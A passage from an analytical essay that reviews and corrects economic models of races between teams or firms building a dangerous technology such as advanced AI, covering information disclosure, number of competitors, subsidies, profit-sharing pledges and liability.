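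The order at low decisiveness can be worked out without a computer. Suppose every team is taking complete precautions. A team with a chance P of winning gains m·P·(1 − P)·e for each unit of safety it cuts and loses P, so it starts cutting when

m·e·(1 − P) > 1.

The team most tempted to cut safety is the one most likely to lose. Under public information, a team knows when it is far behind. Under private information, even the weakest team has to allow for rivals as weak as itself, so its temptation is an average over near and distant rivals. As m rises from zero, risk therefore appears first under public information. In the main example, it appears at m of about 1.3 under public information, 1.6 under private information and 4.8 under no information. Between 1.3 and 1.6, there is some risk under public information but none under private information, which is the opposite of the published claim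 about races dominated by luck.

In the earlier two-team example with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, public information is also safer only when the race is highly decisive. It is much safer than private information when luck plays no part, but at m = 6 the risk is about 19 percent under public information and about 14 percent under private information. Private information is also safer for every enmity between 0 and 1 when capabilities vary only slightly and luck is large compared with the differences.

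The evidence offered for the reversal does not support it, although these checks cover a small part of the parameter space and public information may still become safer as luck increases somewhere else in it. In the cases solved here, luck strengthens the 2013 warning against revealing capabilities to rivals, but the exception to that warning at low µ and low enmity no longer holds. The model therefore no longer supports the article's advice to favour openness early in a race, though that advice also matters less early on, because risk is low in every information condition when m is low.

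When a new model contains an older one as a special case, recovering the old result at that extreme is no evidence that the formulas are right anywhere else. Here, the purpose was to study the region between the extremes. Checking the formulas at a second extreme with a known answer, such as identical capabilities, would have exposed the error with little effort.

### When the loser's precautions count too

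The other assumption that Emery-Xu and colleagues relax is that only the winner's precautions matter. Let γ be the winner's share of overall safety, so that the probability of avoiding disaster is

γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety.

Setting γ = 1 recovers the original model, and γ = 0.5 weights both teams equally. Within this range, putting less weight on the winner increases risk in all three information conditions. The public-information result comes from simulations at m = 5 and m = 10.

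Two mechanisms produce this. One is free-riding, since a team that cuts its safety bears less of the resulting danger in the races it wins. The other is a selection effect. Losers tend to be the less capable teams, which take fewer precautions, so giving them more weight lowers overall safety even if no team changes its behaviour.

The no-information case shows the effect of free-riding alone, because both teams choose the same safety level and it doesn't matter which one loses. Free-riding multiplies the equilibrium safety level by 1 − e·(1 − γ), before the cap at 1. In the main example at infinite m, moving from γ = 1 to γ = 0.5 lowers safety from 0.8 to 0.44 and raises the risk from 20 to 56 percent. If enmity is zero, there is no free-riding, because a team that values a rival's success as much as its own cares about the risk from its own carelessness whoever wins.

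Both mechanisms appear under private information, and they are easy to separate when µ = 1, e = 1 and m is infinite. With γ = 1, a team with capability x chooses s = x/2. The winner's average capability is 2/3, so average safety is 1/3 and the risk is 66.7 percent. If γ falls to 0.5 while every team's choice stays fixed, the loser's safety also counts. The loser's average capability is 1/3, so this selection effect lowers overall safety to 1/4 and raises the risk to 75 percent. Once teams adjust to the new incentives, they choose s = x/3, and this free-riding raises the risk to 83.3 percent. The two effects happen to be equal in this example. The example involves no luck, so the flaw in the private-information formula does not affect it.

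At lower enmity there is a partial offset, because a weak team that expects to lose still benefits from its rival's success and takes more care to avoid spoiling it. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention conditions under which every team of below-average capability takes complete precautions, but these require γ to be below one half, outside the range the article studies. They did simulate that range, though, and found that under public information the direction reverses, with risk falling as the loser's share grows beyond one half. They set this result aside because a team that fails to build the technology is unlikely to be the main source of danger, which is a reasonable argument.

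The weighted average only partly accounts for the loser's effect on risk. If both teams choose a safety level of 0.9, the risk is 10 percent whatever γ is. But if each team runs its own test, and each test has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a disaster for everyone, the risk is 19 percent. The average captures how shared responsibility weakens incentives but leaves out the added risk from having more than one dangerous project, so the model probably understates the risk of accidents during development.

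### What decisiveness leaves unsettled

Using these results in practice requires knowing m, which nobody can measure directly. Emery and colleagues suggest thinking about how research proceeds. If building the technology mostly means scaling up known methods with more computing power, a lead in resources should be highly decisive. If it depends on finding one good idea among very many, the weaker team has a fair chance of finding it first. Both descriptions can fit the same field at once. Asking experts to compare a fully careful team with a fully reckless one would be more concrete, although few real teams come close to either.

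Emery-Xu and colleagues use expressions of confidence as a stand-in for decisiveness, m. In 1939–1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which they read as low decisiveness. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of what a bomb required, and American spending on capability rose steeply. But confidence about when a project will finish differs from m, because two teams could both know the remaining steps exactly and still be so evenly matched that an accident of supply decides the race. The article also dates the start of American secrecy to around 1940, before the confidence that is supposed to explain it.

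The model assumes that both teams know the correct value of m, so it leaves out the effects of mistaken or differing beliefs. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a state which thinks luck matters a great deal might still cut corners if it believes its rival thinks otherwise. Exaggerated claims that progress is fast and certain could raise the risk for the same reason.

The model has only two teams, so it cannot test the 2013 claims about the number of teams. It also cannot distinguish being close to the rival from being close to the front, which would differ in a field of five. Because teams choose only once, decisiveness (m) cannot change during the race. But in the paper's own account of the bomb, decisiveness rises as research advances, so a team would want to revise its precautions along the way.

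The model also treats what teams know as given. Real teams decide whether to publish, boast, conceal or spy, and they may see a rival's progress only after a delay, as firms do in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) cites recent work on firms that choose to reveal private information during patent and research races. Teams that choose to reveal their capability probably differ from those that don't, so the average effect of public information in these models may be a poor estimate of the effect of any particular announcement.

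The model also assumes that every unit of safety reduces performance by the same amount and that teams know exactly what their precautions achieve. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge both restrictions in an August 2023 working paper, but the conclusion of the published article no longer mentions them. Because of the second assumption, the model may overstate how much protection luck provides. Lowering m makes the race to build the technology uncertain but leaves safety research perfectly predictable. If nobody in a field can predict which research will succeed, they probably can't predict which precautions will work either, and the working paper notes that this kind of uncertainty would lead a risk-averse state to invest less in safety.

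## How many teams there are and how they differ

The 2013 claim that extra teams raise the danger could refer to two different changes. A new team may arrive with its own money, staff and computing power, or existing resources may be split among more teams, as when researchers leave a laboratory and take part of its funding to a rival. The 2013 model covers only the first change, because adding a team in it doesn't weaken the others. A merger in the model just removes a team, whereas a real merger pools two teams' resources.

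### Dividing a fixed pool

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed, so the industry as a whole moves faster and catastrophe becomes more likely if the technology arrives. Above a critical market size, the firms' expected payoff from reaching their goal turns from positive to negative, yet they keep racing. Giving every firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk changes direction at that same market size.

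A simpler model than theirs, used here only as an illustration, has all of these properties. Each of n firms has a budget K. It spends a fraction f on speed and the rest on safety, and it finishes at a rate of f·K. If it finishes first, the chance of disaster is f. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the others, disaster costs every firm 1, and firms discount the future at a rate of 1 per unit of time. In equilibrium,

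1 − 4f = P × [(1 − f)/n − f], where P = n·f·K / (1 + n·f·K).

The left-hand side is a firm's gain from slightly more speed. Finishing now is worth 1 − 2f on average, but diverting money from safety also makes the firm's own technology more dangerous, which reduces the gain by another 2f. The right-hand side is the expected payoff from letting the race continue, which the firm gives up by finishing now. The bracketed term is the average value to one firm when the technology arrives, since each firm has a 1/n chance of the prize but bears the full loss from a disaster. P discounts that value for the wait and approaches 1 as the industry speeds up.

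The table gives the risk of disaster if the technology arrives, in percent.

| | 1 firm | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total budget of 20, divided equally** | 11.6 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| **Budget of 10 for each firm** | 14.5 | 21.4 | 25.0 | 27.0 |
| **Budget of 1 for each firm** | 22.5 | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |

Both kinds of increase in n raise the risk here by similar amounts, but their effects on total speed differ much more. Going from two firms to four raises the industry's total speed from 4.3 to 5.4 when the firms share a pool of 20, and to 10.8 when each newcomer brings its own 10.

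### Racing towards an expected loss

The bracket in the equation is zero when n = 3 and f = ¼, whatever the budget, so three is the critical market size in this example. With four firms and a budget of 10 each, the arrival of the technology is worth about −0.09 to each firm, so all four would be better off if nobody built it. But a firm that left while the others carried on would lower its expected payoff from −0.08 to −0.24, because it would still face the others' disasters with no chance of the prize. UChicago Harris (2026), from the policy school where two of the authors work, quotes Dziuda as saying that, since a catastrophe would also reach firms outside the race, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In this model each firm would race even if it were sure that everyone else understood the danger, whereas *The Manhattan Trap* treats racing as a failure of trust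 that reassurance could cure.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly attributes cuts in safety to fear of preemption, which arises whenever leading is better than following. Teams can therefore have a reason to race even when both outcomes are bad.

The critical size depends heavily on how bad disaster is. In the illustration, it is 2 + 1/D firms, where disaster is D times as bad as a safe win is good. For D = 10, the critical size is 2.1 firms, and the risk of disaster at that size is only 4.5 percent. A race can therefore have a negative expected value for its participants even when each is fairly careful.

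The same bracket explains the effect of larger budgets, which bring the technology's arrival closer. If arrival is good for the firms on average, they have more to lose by spoiling it, so they spend a larger share on safety. In the table, raising each budget from 1 to 10 cuts the risk with two firms from 23.9 to 21.4 percent. If arrival is bad for them on average, they have less to protect and gamble more on winning, so the same budget increase raises the risk with four firms from 25.9 to 27.0 percent. With three firms, larger budgets have no effect. These effects are small compared with the ten-point change from dividing one firm's budget of 20 between two, though other equations could give different sizes.

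### When more competitors make a race safer

A year earlier, one of the three authors had reached the opposite conclusion about the number of teams. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds that two competitors are the worst case and that adding more reduces recklessness. In this model, every team ends up with a working product and chooses how loosely to restrict it. Looser restrictions make a product stronger, but beyond some unknown threshold they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The threshold is the same for every product, so the least restricted one determines the risk.

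Catastrophe costs each team 1, and winning is worth π. A team's chance of winning is its strength raised to the power α, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all teams, so α has much the same role as decisiveness (m) in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues. If risk rises in proportion to looseness, Polborn's formula for the safest equilibrium simplifies to

risk / (1 − risk) = α·π·(n − 1) / (n·(n + π)).

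When n ≥ 2 and π < 1, the right-hand side falls as n grows. With more rivals, a small cut in safety is less likely to decide who wins, while the team's own loss in a catastrophe hardly changes. In the 2013 model with no information, extra rivals instead reduce the expected loss from a small cut in safety and leave the gain unchanged.

The formula overstates the benefit of having more teams, because it checks only whether a team would gain from loosening its restrictions very slightly. With ten teams, α = 30 and π = 0.1, the formula gives a risk of 21.1 percent. A team that then loosened its restrictions by 10 percent would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent and the risk only to 23.2 percent. The team would gain from doing so, so the formula's answer is not an equilibrium. The table compares the formula's results with the safest equilibrium when teams can change their restrictions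 by any amount and have room to loosen them further. All figures are risks in percent, with π = 0.1.

| | 2 teams | 3 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **α = 30, published formula** | 41.7 | 39.2 | 32.0 | 21.1 |
| **α = 30, steps of any size** | 41.7 | 40.5 | 38.0 | 34.4 |
| **α = 3, published formula** | 6.7 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| **α = 3, steps of any size** | 6.7 | 6.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

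Adding teams still lowers risk in these cases, but at α = 30 going from two teams to ten lowers it by about 7 points instead of 21. There is also always an equilibrium in which every team is as reckless as possible, because a team that tightens its restrictions alone loses strength without making anyone safer. Polborn expects teams to settle on the safest equilibrium, which requires them to have some way to coordinate.

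The shared threshold matters more than either of these points, because it makes ten products with equally loose safety standards exactly as dangerous as one. This assumption fits a hazard built into the technology itself, such as Polborn's example of the 1942 fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It fits accidents less well, because each extra laboratory adds its own risk.

In Gan's model, the effect of adding laboratories depends on how the industry's total danger is assumed to change with their number. If the total danger at a given pace stays the same, each laboratory bears a smaller part of the danger it creates as the number grows, and each races harder. If every laboratory instead brings its own fixed amount of danger, the prize's incentive to race can peak and then decline as laboratories are added. It peaks at three laboratories when the prize is worth three times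 what each keeps by surviving. Past the peak, individual laboratories may slow down, but in Gan's calibrated cases, which go up to five laboratories, the total risk still rises because there are more sources of it.

How the number of teams affects the risk of disaster depends on whether losing teams' systems can also cause one and whether the teams' systems would tend to fail together. Several AI companies now have comparable systems in use, so it seems wrong to count only the winner's. Whether the systems would fail together is harder to judge. Similar training methods could give them a common weakness, but accidents caused by poor security or careless staff would be closer to independent.

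### Helping the leader or the laggard

The teams so far have had equal resources. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let them differ, and ask what happens when a government or a supplier changes the price of computing power. Each team buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its chance of winning is its share of total performance, and

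performance = B × (computing power for performance)^β,

odds of no disaster = A × (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ.

Odds of 9 correspond to a 90 percent chance of no disaster. The exponents α and β (this α is unrelated to Polborn's) measure how well extra computing power translates into safety and performance, respectively. The important parameter is the elasticity θ. When performance rises by 1 percent, the odds of no disaster fall by about θ percent unless the team spends more on safety. A high θ means capable systems are much harder to make safe, and a negative θ means better performance makes safety easier.

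For two identical teams, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive computing power makes the race safer if and only if θ > α/β. This is because, above that threshold, a team that scales up both kinds of spending becomes less safe. For example, if α and β are both 0.5, a team that doubles both kinds of spending multiplies its odds of avoiding disaster by 2 to the power 0.5 − 0.5θ. If its chance of avoiding disaster was 90 percent, it rises to 91.5 percent if θ is 0.5 and falls to 86.4 percent if θ is 2. As evidence that safety may keep up, Jensen and colleagues cite earlier work in which helpful and harmless language models improved similarly with size, but harmlessness in a chatbot is weak evidence about θ for a system capable of catastrophe.

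A modest subsidy to one team can make the race more dangerous, but a large enough one pushes the chance of disaster towards zero in the model. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured team stops worrying about performance and spends its cheap computing power on safety. This result assumes that performance is valuable only for winning. A team that also wanted its technology sooner, or earned more from a stronger system, would still put some effort into performance.

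For moderate subsidies, suppose the leader gets more performance than the laggard from the same computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the leader is safer than helping the laggard whenever θ is above −1, which covers every case where performance makes safety harder. If each team carries an independent risk, the choice depends on θ:

- At low θ, helping the laggard is safer. Both teams are willing to spend on safety, and a subsidy to the leader would put pressure on the laggard to cut corners.
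- At high θ, helping the leader is safer. Safety is expensive for both teams, so bringing them level makes them compete by neglecting it, while a wider lead lets the front-runner take more care.

The argument for helping the leader is consistent with the public-information results of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where risk fell sharply as the gap widened. But even the better of the two subsidies may be harmful. In an example where the leader is twice as productive and the subsidy halves one team's price, giving no subsidy is the safest policy at the highest values of θ.

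Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model algebraically, so they use a program that repeatedly lets each team respond to the other until neither changes its choice. They accept a claim if it holds for every set of parameters they test, and they describe the results as robust observations, not strict mathematical results. The scaling argument independently supports the condition θ > α/β. The claims about unequal teams rest only on the tested parameters, so their exact boundaries are less certain.

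### When teams disagree about safety

Teams may also differ in how hard they think safety is. Jensen and colleagues model this with A, the productivity of safety spending. In their main example, one team knows the true value of A, the other overestimates it, and each knows what the other believes. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the disagreement is large enough, subsidising the cautious team is safer than subsidising the overconfident one. With a smaller disagreement, the reverse can be true. The result also fails when each team carries an independent risk. This is probably because an overconfident team remains dangerous after losing, and cheaper computing power would let it buy more safety as well as more performance.

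A team may instead be cautious because it would suffer more from a disaster. It is then often better to subsidise the less cautious team, because the cautious one keeps most of its precautions under pressure and relieving that pressure changes little. Its rival is more easily pushed into dropping precautions and has more room to improve. The advice to "support the responsible team" therefore depends on whether the team is responsible because it sees a danger its rival misses or because it has more to lose.

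In Polborn's model, even cautious teams act as recklessly as the most reckless one, because any other team that held back would weaken itself without lowering the risk. With two teams, α = 30 and π = 0.1 for the keener one, the risk is 41.7 percent however little the other values winning. If the keener team's π falls to 0.05, and the other's is no higher, the risk drops to 26.8 percent. To lower the risk, a policy would have to change the keenest team's incentives, which a subsidy to its careful rival would not do.

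### Mergers, computing limits and cautious entrants

The case for merging is strongest when the merger leaves a single team. In the 2013 model and in Polborn's, a team without rivals takes complete precautions, and in the illustration above one firm is much safer than two. Going from five teams to four lowers the risk if the firms share a fixed pool, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume, but slightly raises it in Polborn's model. It can also raise the risk in the 2013 model when capability matters greatly and each team knows only its own capability.

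A government may also find it hard to choose the number of teams. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) models a contest in which every team that enters pays for its research whether or not it wins. Only the most competitive teams enter, so the race itself determines how many there are. The paper predicts that the number will stay small. A merger that made the remaining teams weaker or less eager could lead a new team to enter.

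Whether limits on computing power improve safety depends on two conditions. The first is technical. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, scarcity helps identical teams only if θ exceeds α/β. The second is market size, since extra resources make firms safer when the market is below the critical size. The illustration of the critical size isolates this second effect because in it doubling both kinds of spending leaves the risk unchanged, which corresponds to the boundary θ = α/β, so only incentives change. UChicago Harris reports that in some settings the authors favour limiting the number of competitors and then giving those that remain enough resources for both speed and safety. That advice would backfire if θ were high enough for the technical effect to dominate.

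A cautious entrant, such as a public laboratory, can help only if it changes its rivals' behaviour or has a good chance of winning. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that such an entrant can improve welfare in some environments, and UChicago Harris adds that competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution. Gan finds that the response depends on the number of rivals. When laboratories start out equal, a small act of restraint by one makes the others slow down only if the prize exceeds N(N − 2) times what each laboratory keeps by surviving, where N is the number of laboratories. Any prize is enough with two laboratories, but it must be more than 3 times that amount with three and more than 15 times with five. Below those thresholds, the others speed up. The model of Jensen and colleagues cannot show whether a cautious entrant helps, because it has two teams and neither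 can enter or leave.

Dziuda acknowledges that competition often benefits consumers and encourages innovation, but payoffs that cover only the teams leave those benefits out. They also leave out the danger of giving one company or government sole control of a powerful technology, which is the main drawback of the merger that comes out best in these models. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may rush to deploy AI too early, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

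It may also be possible to keep several teams and remove the advantage of being ahead. In Gan's model, if every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately, the laboratories slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly, however many there are. Nobody can gain a lead, and each laboratory's research moves the shared frontier, so each takes account of all the danger it adds. The result depends on complete and immediate publication, because a delay restores part of the head start and private research restores the reason to hurry. Publishing also lets foreign rivals read the findings.

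## What winning, losing and disaster are worth

A team's willingness to trade safety for speed depends on what it thinks each possible outcome is worth. The inequality in *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* multiplies the relative rise in a team's chance of winning by the share of expected value it would lose if the rival won. Shifting funds from safety to speed benefits the team only if that product exceeds the relative fall in safety.

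### When speed is worth the danger

The post calls the cliff unrealistic. It also calls it unrealistic that teams can move arbitrarily small amounts of their budgets between safety and speed, but keeps that assumption. According to the post, the cliff causes a race to the bottom even among teams that would much rather a rival succeed than a disaster happen.

Ruling out tiny shifts in safety would probably help less than removing the cliff. Suppose two equal teams face the cliff, enmity (e) is 0.5, a coin toss settles ties, and safety can change only in steps of 0.05. If both teams are at safety level s, each expects a payoff of 0.75s. A team that undercuts the other by one step expects s − 0.05, so undercutting helps it only while s is above 0.2. The race to the bottom stops at 0.2, where the technology still fails four times in five.

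The post then applies its inequality to particular cases, two of which need correcting. In one, a team has no rival, and the world stays as it is if the team fails. The post assumes this outcome is only as safe as the team's technology, but a technology nobody builds cannot cause a disaster. After this correction, a team whose technology has a 70 percent chance of being safe should put all its effort into safety research if the status quo is worth more than 70 percent of a safe win. The value of the status quo includes the chance of building the technology safely later.

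In the other case, a reckless rival is likely to win. As the team moves towards the rival's budget, its chance of winning rises linearly to one half and its safety falls linearly to the rival's level. The post's original answer contained an error, which a reader corrected with the author's agreement. On the corrected answer, a team that values the rival's safe victory as highly as its own should speed up only while its chance of winning is below 25 percent. A team that starts at 10 percent should go three eighths of the way towards the rival's budget. Its only motive is safety, because its technology is still safer than the rival's. Hostility adds little to this motive. With e = 0.4 and a rival half as safe, the team should speed up if its starting chance is below 29 percent, rather than 25 percent.

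The post also considers a disaster so bad that a rival's victory looks almost as good as one's own. This case brings out something that the 2013 model's scale hides. Because that model sets a safe win at 1 and disaster at 0, enmity is really a ratio:

e = (own safe win − rival's safe win) / (own safe win − disaster).

In the 2013 model, a worse disaster makes teams more careful because it makes the denominator larger and enmity smaller. If a safe win is worth 1 and a rival's safe win is worth 0, then disaster values of 0, −1 and −9 give enmities of 1, 0.5 and 0.1. With two teams, µ = 1 and public information, the corresponding risks of disaster are 67, 42 and 10 percent.

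One reader of the post argued that, since real races have no cliff, letting teams learn more about each other probably does little harm. But in the two-team races with luck that were solved earlier, public information was still riskier than private information.

### Sharing the prize

If the gap between winning and losing drives the race, a natural remedy is to narrow it. Bova and colleagues do this by adding a windfall clause, their profit-sharing pledge, to the 2013 model. The winner donates a share τ of the prize, and d measures how bad the firms think the donation is on the same scale as enmity. If the technology works, the payoffs are

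winner: 1 − τ·d

loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d).

The gap between them is (1 − τ)·e. Dividing it by the winner's payoff gives the enmity of an ordinary 2013 race with the same equilibrium:

effective enmity = e·(1 − τ) / (1 − τ·d).

For two firms with µ = 2, e = 0.5 and public information, the risk of disaster without a clause is 23 percent and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. If the firms pledge half the prize to causes with d = 0.3, effective enmity drops to 0.29, the risk falls to 14 percent, and the expected payoff rises to 0.62. If they pledge the whole prize, winning is worth no more than losing, so the risk falls to zero and the expected payoff rises to 0.70.

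In the model, a pledge's effect depends on how the firms value the donations. If they consider the donations as bad as disaster (d = 1), effective enmity stays at e however large the pledge is, because the model assumes that a loser's benefit from a rival's safe victory is proportional to the profits the rival keeps. If losers mainly value having survived, a pledge would narrow the gap between winning and losing even if the money were wasted.

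Firms that do not yet know their capabilities gain from a full pledge whenever d is below 1 minus their expected payoff without a clause. That limit is 0.42 in the two-firm example and 0.67 with five firms. Bova and colleagues conclude that the more dangerous the race, the easier it is to get firms to sign. Their clause takes effect only if every firm signs, so no firm can benefit from the safer race without pledging.

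Bova and colleagues also argue that the promise is credible, because firms that later learn their positions would still prefer the original clause to none. Their example contradicts this. Under a full pledge with d = 0.3, the leader gets 0.70. Without a clause, it gets its own safety level, which is above 0.70 whenever it leads by more than 0.35, as it does in 68 percent of races. In 56 percent, the lead is so wide that the leader would take complete precautions anyway, so any donation it dislikes only makes it worse off. A renegotiated pledge can suit a leader in a closer race. For example, a leader that would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6 could pledge 49 percent of the prize, become completely safe and get 0.85. But the firm most likely to owe the money often has the strongest reason to escape the clause, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough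 to obstruct the courts.

### When a rival's launch is a free test

In the 2013 model, a disaster ends the game, so nobody can learn from one. Choi and colleagues study accidents that firms survive. In their model, each of two firms has a finished technology that may be unsafe and decides whether to launch it now or wait one period.

A launch reveals whether the technology is safe. If it is, the firm earns profits in both periods. If not, the technology causes harm once, and the firm pays part of the cost as liability and withdraws the product. A firm that waits can run a beta test, which catches an unsafe technology with some probability and never flags a safe one. It can also learn from its rival's launch, because the two technologies may share flaws. But if its rival launches a safe product first, the rival keeps more than half the customers. When both firms launch, they split profits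 and liability equally.

The table uses illustrative values. Each technology has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, and the two are either both safe or both unsafe. A safe product earns 1 per period for the whole market, and an unsafe one costs 1 in liability. An early launch loses 0.2 on average in the first period, so only its later benefits can justify it. The middle columns show one firm's expected payoff.

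| First mover keeps | Test catches | Both launch | Launch alone | Wait alone | Both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 | Both wait, at a loss to both |
| 60% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.14 | Both wait |
| 90% | 75% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.07 | Both launch |
| 90% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.14 | Both launch, at a loss to both |

The bottom row shows a familiar race to the bottom. Testing is good enough that both firms would do better if both waited, but neither does because waiting alone would give the other a head start.

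The top row is a prisoner's dilemma in which each firm is tempted to wait. A firm that launches alone loses 0.2 at first and then earns 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, for a total of 0.04. Its rival enters only if the product proves safe, and earns 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 with no risk of liability. Each firm therefore waits for the other to go first, and both end up with 0.07 when they could have had 0.10. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

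In the baseline, a team gains nothing from watching a rival take a risk, so this outcome cannot occur. Such free-riding requires an accident that teams can survive, reverse and learn from. Choi and colleagues find a second reason to wait, which applies even when the rivals' technologies share no flaws. When technologies are probably unsafe and a head start is worth little, a firm may hold back in the hope that its rival will fail and leave it the whole market.

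When liability equals one period's profit and both periods are weighted equally, launching at once is best for the firms, both individually and jointly, if the technology is less than 50 percent likely to be unsafe. Above 50 percent, a race to the bottom is possible, up to 55 percent if the first mover keeps 60 percent of the market and up to 64 percent if it keeps 90 percent. From there to about 73 percent, insufficient entry is possible. Both distortions arise only for some combinations of test quality and correlation. Above about 73 percent, competition causes no distortion because the danger is so great that no firm launches early, whether the firms compete or cooperate.

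These boundaries assume that firms settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. If they don't, fear of missing out makes races more common. Suppose testing is perfect, the chance of being unsafe is 55 percent and the first mover keeps 80 percent. Leaving aside the benefit of a head start, launching early reduces a firm's payoff by 0.10 if it does so alone and by 0.05 if its rival does too and shares the loss. The head start is valuable only if both technologies are safe, since otherwise there is no rival to hold off. If the technologies are independent, the head start is worth 0.06, so a firm launches early only if it expects its rival to. If they are identical, it is worth 0.135, so both firms launch early whatever they expect their rival to do. Building every system the same way therefore makes a race more likely.

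These comparisons use the firms' joint profit as the standard, which may differ from society's interest. In the top row of the table, the firms' hesitation is good for everyone else once the harm from an unsafe product exceeds about 1.2 times the value of one period of a safe product to firms and customers together. In a catastrophe, what Choi and colleagues call insufficient entry would therefore happen to benefit society. They also show that making a single firm pay for all the harm would make it too cautious, because it doesn't receive all the benefits. If customers gain three times as much as the firm, the right liability is a quarter of the harm.

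### Whether a shared disaster deters

Liability falls on the firm that launches, so raising it discourages an early launch. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a loss common to all players has no such effect, however large it is. Two players are each ready to launch a technology that is safe with probability π. Winning is worth V, a launch costs I, the loser gets a share S of the prize, and disaster costs each player D. The player that launches first expects

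(1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I,

and the other expects

S·π·V − (1 − π)·D.

A player launches when leading is better than following. The disaster term is the same in both lines and cancels, which leaves

V > I / ((1 − 2S)·π).

With I = 1, π = 0.8 and S = 0, players launch as soon as V exceeds 1.25, whatever D is. But a launch is worth making for its own sake only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)·D) / π, which is 26.25 when D is 100 and 251.25 when D is 1,000. The paper calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because players launch there even though they expect to lose by it. Raising D widens the region without slowing anyone down. (The paper gives the region's width the wrong sign, and its condition for the region to exist contains a stray V, but neither slip affects this result.)

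The algebra is right, and the result depends on an assumption in the follower's payoff. That payoff includes the full risk of disaster because a player that holds back expects its rival to launch at the same moment with equally safe technology, so holding back changes only who wins.

To see how much depends on this, let w be the chance that the rival launches if the player waits, with nobody launching otherwise. When S = 0, the player launches if

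V > (I + (1 − w)·(1 − π)·D) / π.

Setting w = 1 gives the paper's result. At any lower value of w, the comparison includes D again. The table gives the smallest prize for which a player launches.

| If the player waits | D = 10 | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rival certain to launch, equally safe** | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| **Rival 90 percent likely to launch, equally safe** | 1.5 | 3.75 | 26.25 |
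| **Rival certain not to launch** | 3.75 | 26.25 | 251.25 |
| **Rival certain to launch, with a 75 percent chance of being safe** | 0.63 | any prize | any prize |

A large disaster deters even when restraint has only a 10 percent chance of preventing the launch. The paper's contrast with nuclear deterrence also depends on whether waiting can avoid the disaster. Nuclear war would be a shared disaster too, but in the paper's nuclear case a state that doesn't strike first survives (w = 0), so D raises the threshold.

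The paper defends its assumption on the grounds that it describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Another argument, which works backwards, assumes both players are sure that the prize will one day be large enough to justify a launch despite the danger. Just before that day, each would rather launch than be beaten, so each expects the other to launch slightly early and plans to launch earlier still. The same reasoning applies to earlier and earlier dates, back to the point where the prize makes a launch barely worthwhile. But if disaster is so bad that a launch will never be worthwhile, that day never comes and the argument doesn't apply. Two players that trust each other can then go on waiting. In this model a larger D can make mutual restraint an equilibrium, but it can't rule out mutual racing.

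In the last row of the table, D has the opposite effect. A player that believes it is more careful than its rival sees its own launch as a way to prevent disaster. This extra motive, which the paper calls the saviour premium, equals D times the difference in safety, so the players who fear disaster most may be the quickest to launch. The same motive is behind the post's advice to speed up against a reckless rival. If each side believes it is the safer one, both speed up, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

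According to the paper, a "warning shot", a limited accident that reveals how bad a disaster could be, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. That follows only if w = 1. If w is lower, a higher estimate of D raises the threshold. An accident might also lower w by convincing each side that the other has become more hesitant.

Two remedies in the paper change the payoffs directly. One is private liability, which puts a cost on the launching player alone, so it doesn't cancel out. The paper calculates that this cost must equal 2D to match the social optimum, since disaster hits both players, and notes that nobody could post that much collateral. Its formula charges the liability only if the technology fails, but in its text a player forfeits the collateral for launching without a safety certificate, whatever happens next. If the penalty is certain, it can be smaller, and 2(1 − π)·D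 would be enough, or 0.4D when π is 0.8. Nobody could post that much for a true catastrophe either, but players could post it for a wider range of smaller disasters.

The other remedy is sharing the prize. With D = 100, the loser's share would have to be about 49 percent. At exactly half, following is always better than leading because the follower avoids the cost of the launch. Each player would then wait for the other to launch, as the firms in Choi and colleagues' model wait for each other to test the market.

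### Which assumptions change the direction

Sharing the prize in the 2013 model changes the size of the risk but none of the comparative statics, because the result is the same model with lower enmity. It can, however, change rankings, such as whether private or public information is safer. With two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 and no luck, private information is safer, with a risk of 19 percent against 23 percent for public information. Pledging 59 percent of the prize to causes with d = 0.3 halves effective enmity. Public information is then safer, with a risk of 12 percent against 13 percent, so a government that arranged such a pledge would also have to rethink its disclosure policy.

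The effect of a worse disaster can change direction altogether. A team compares what it gains by going ahead with

D × (chance of disaster if it goes ahead − chance of disaster if it holds back).

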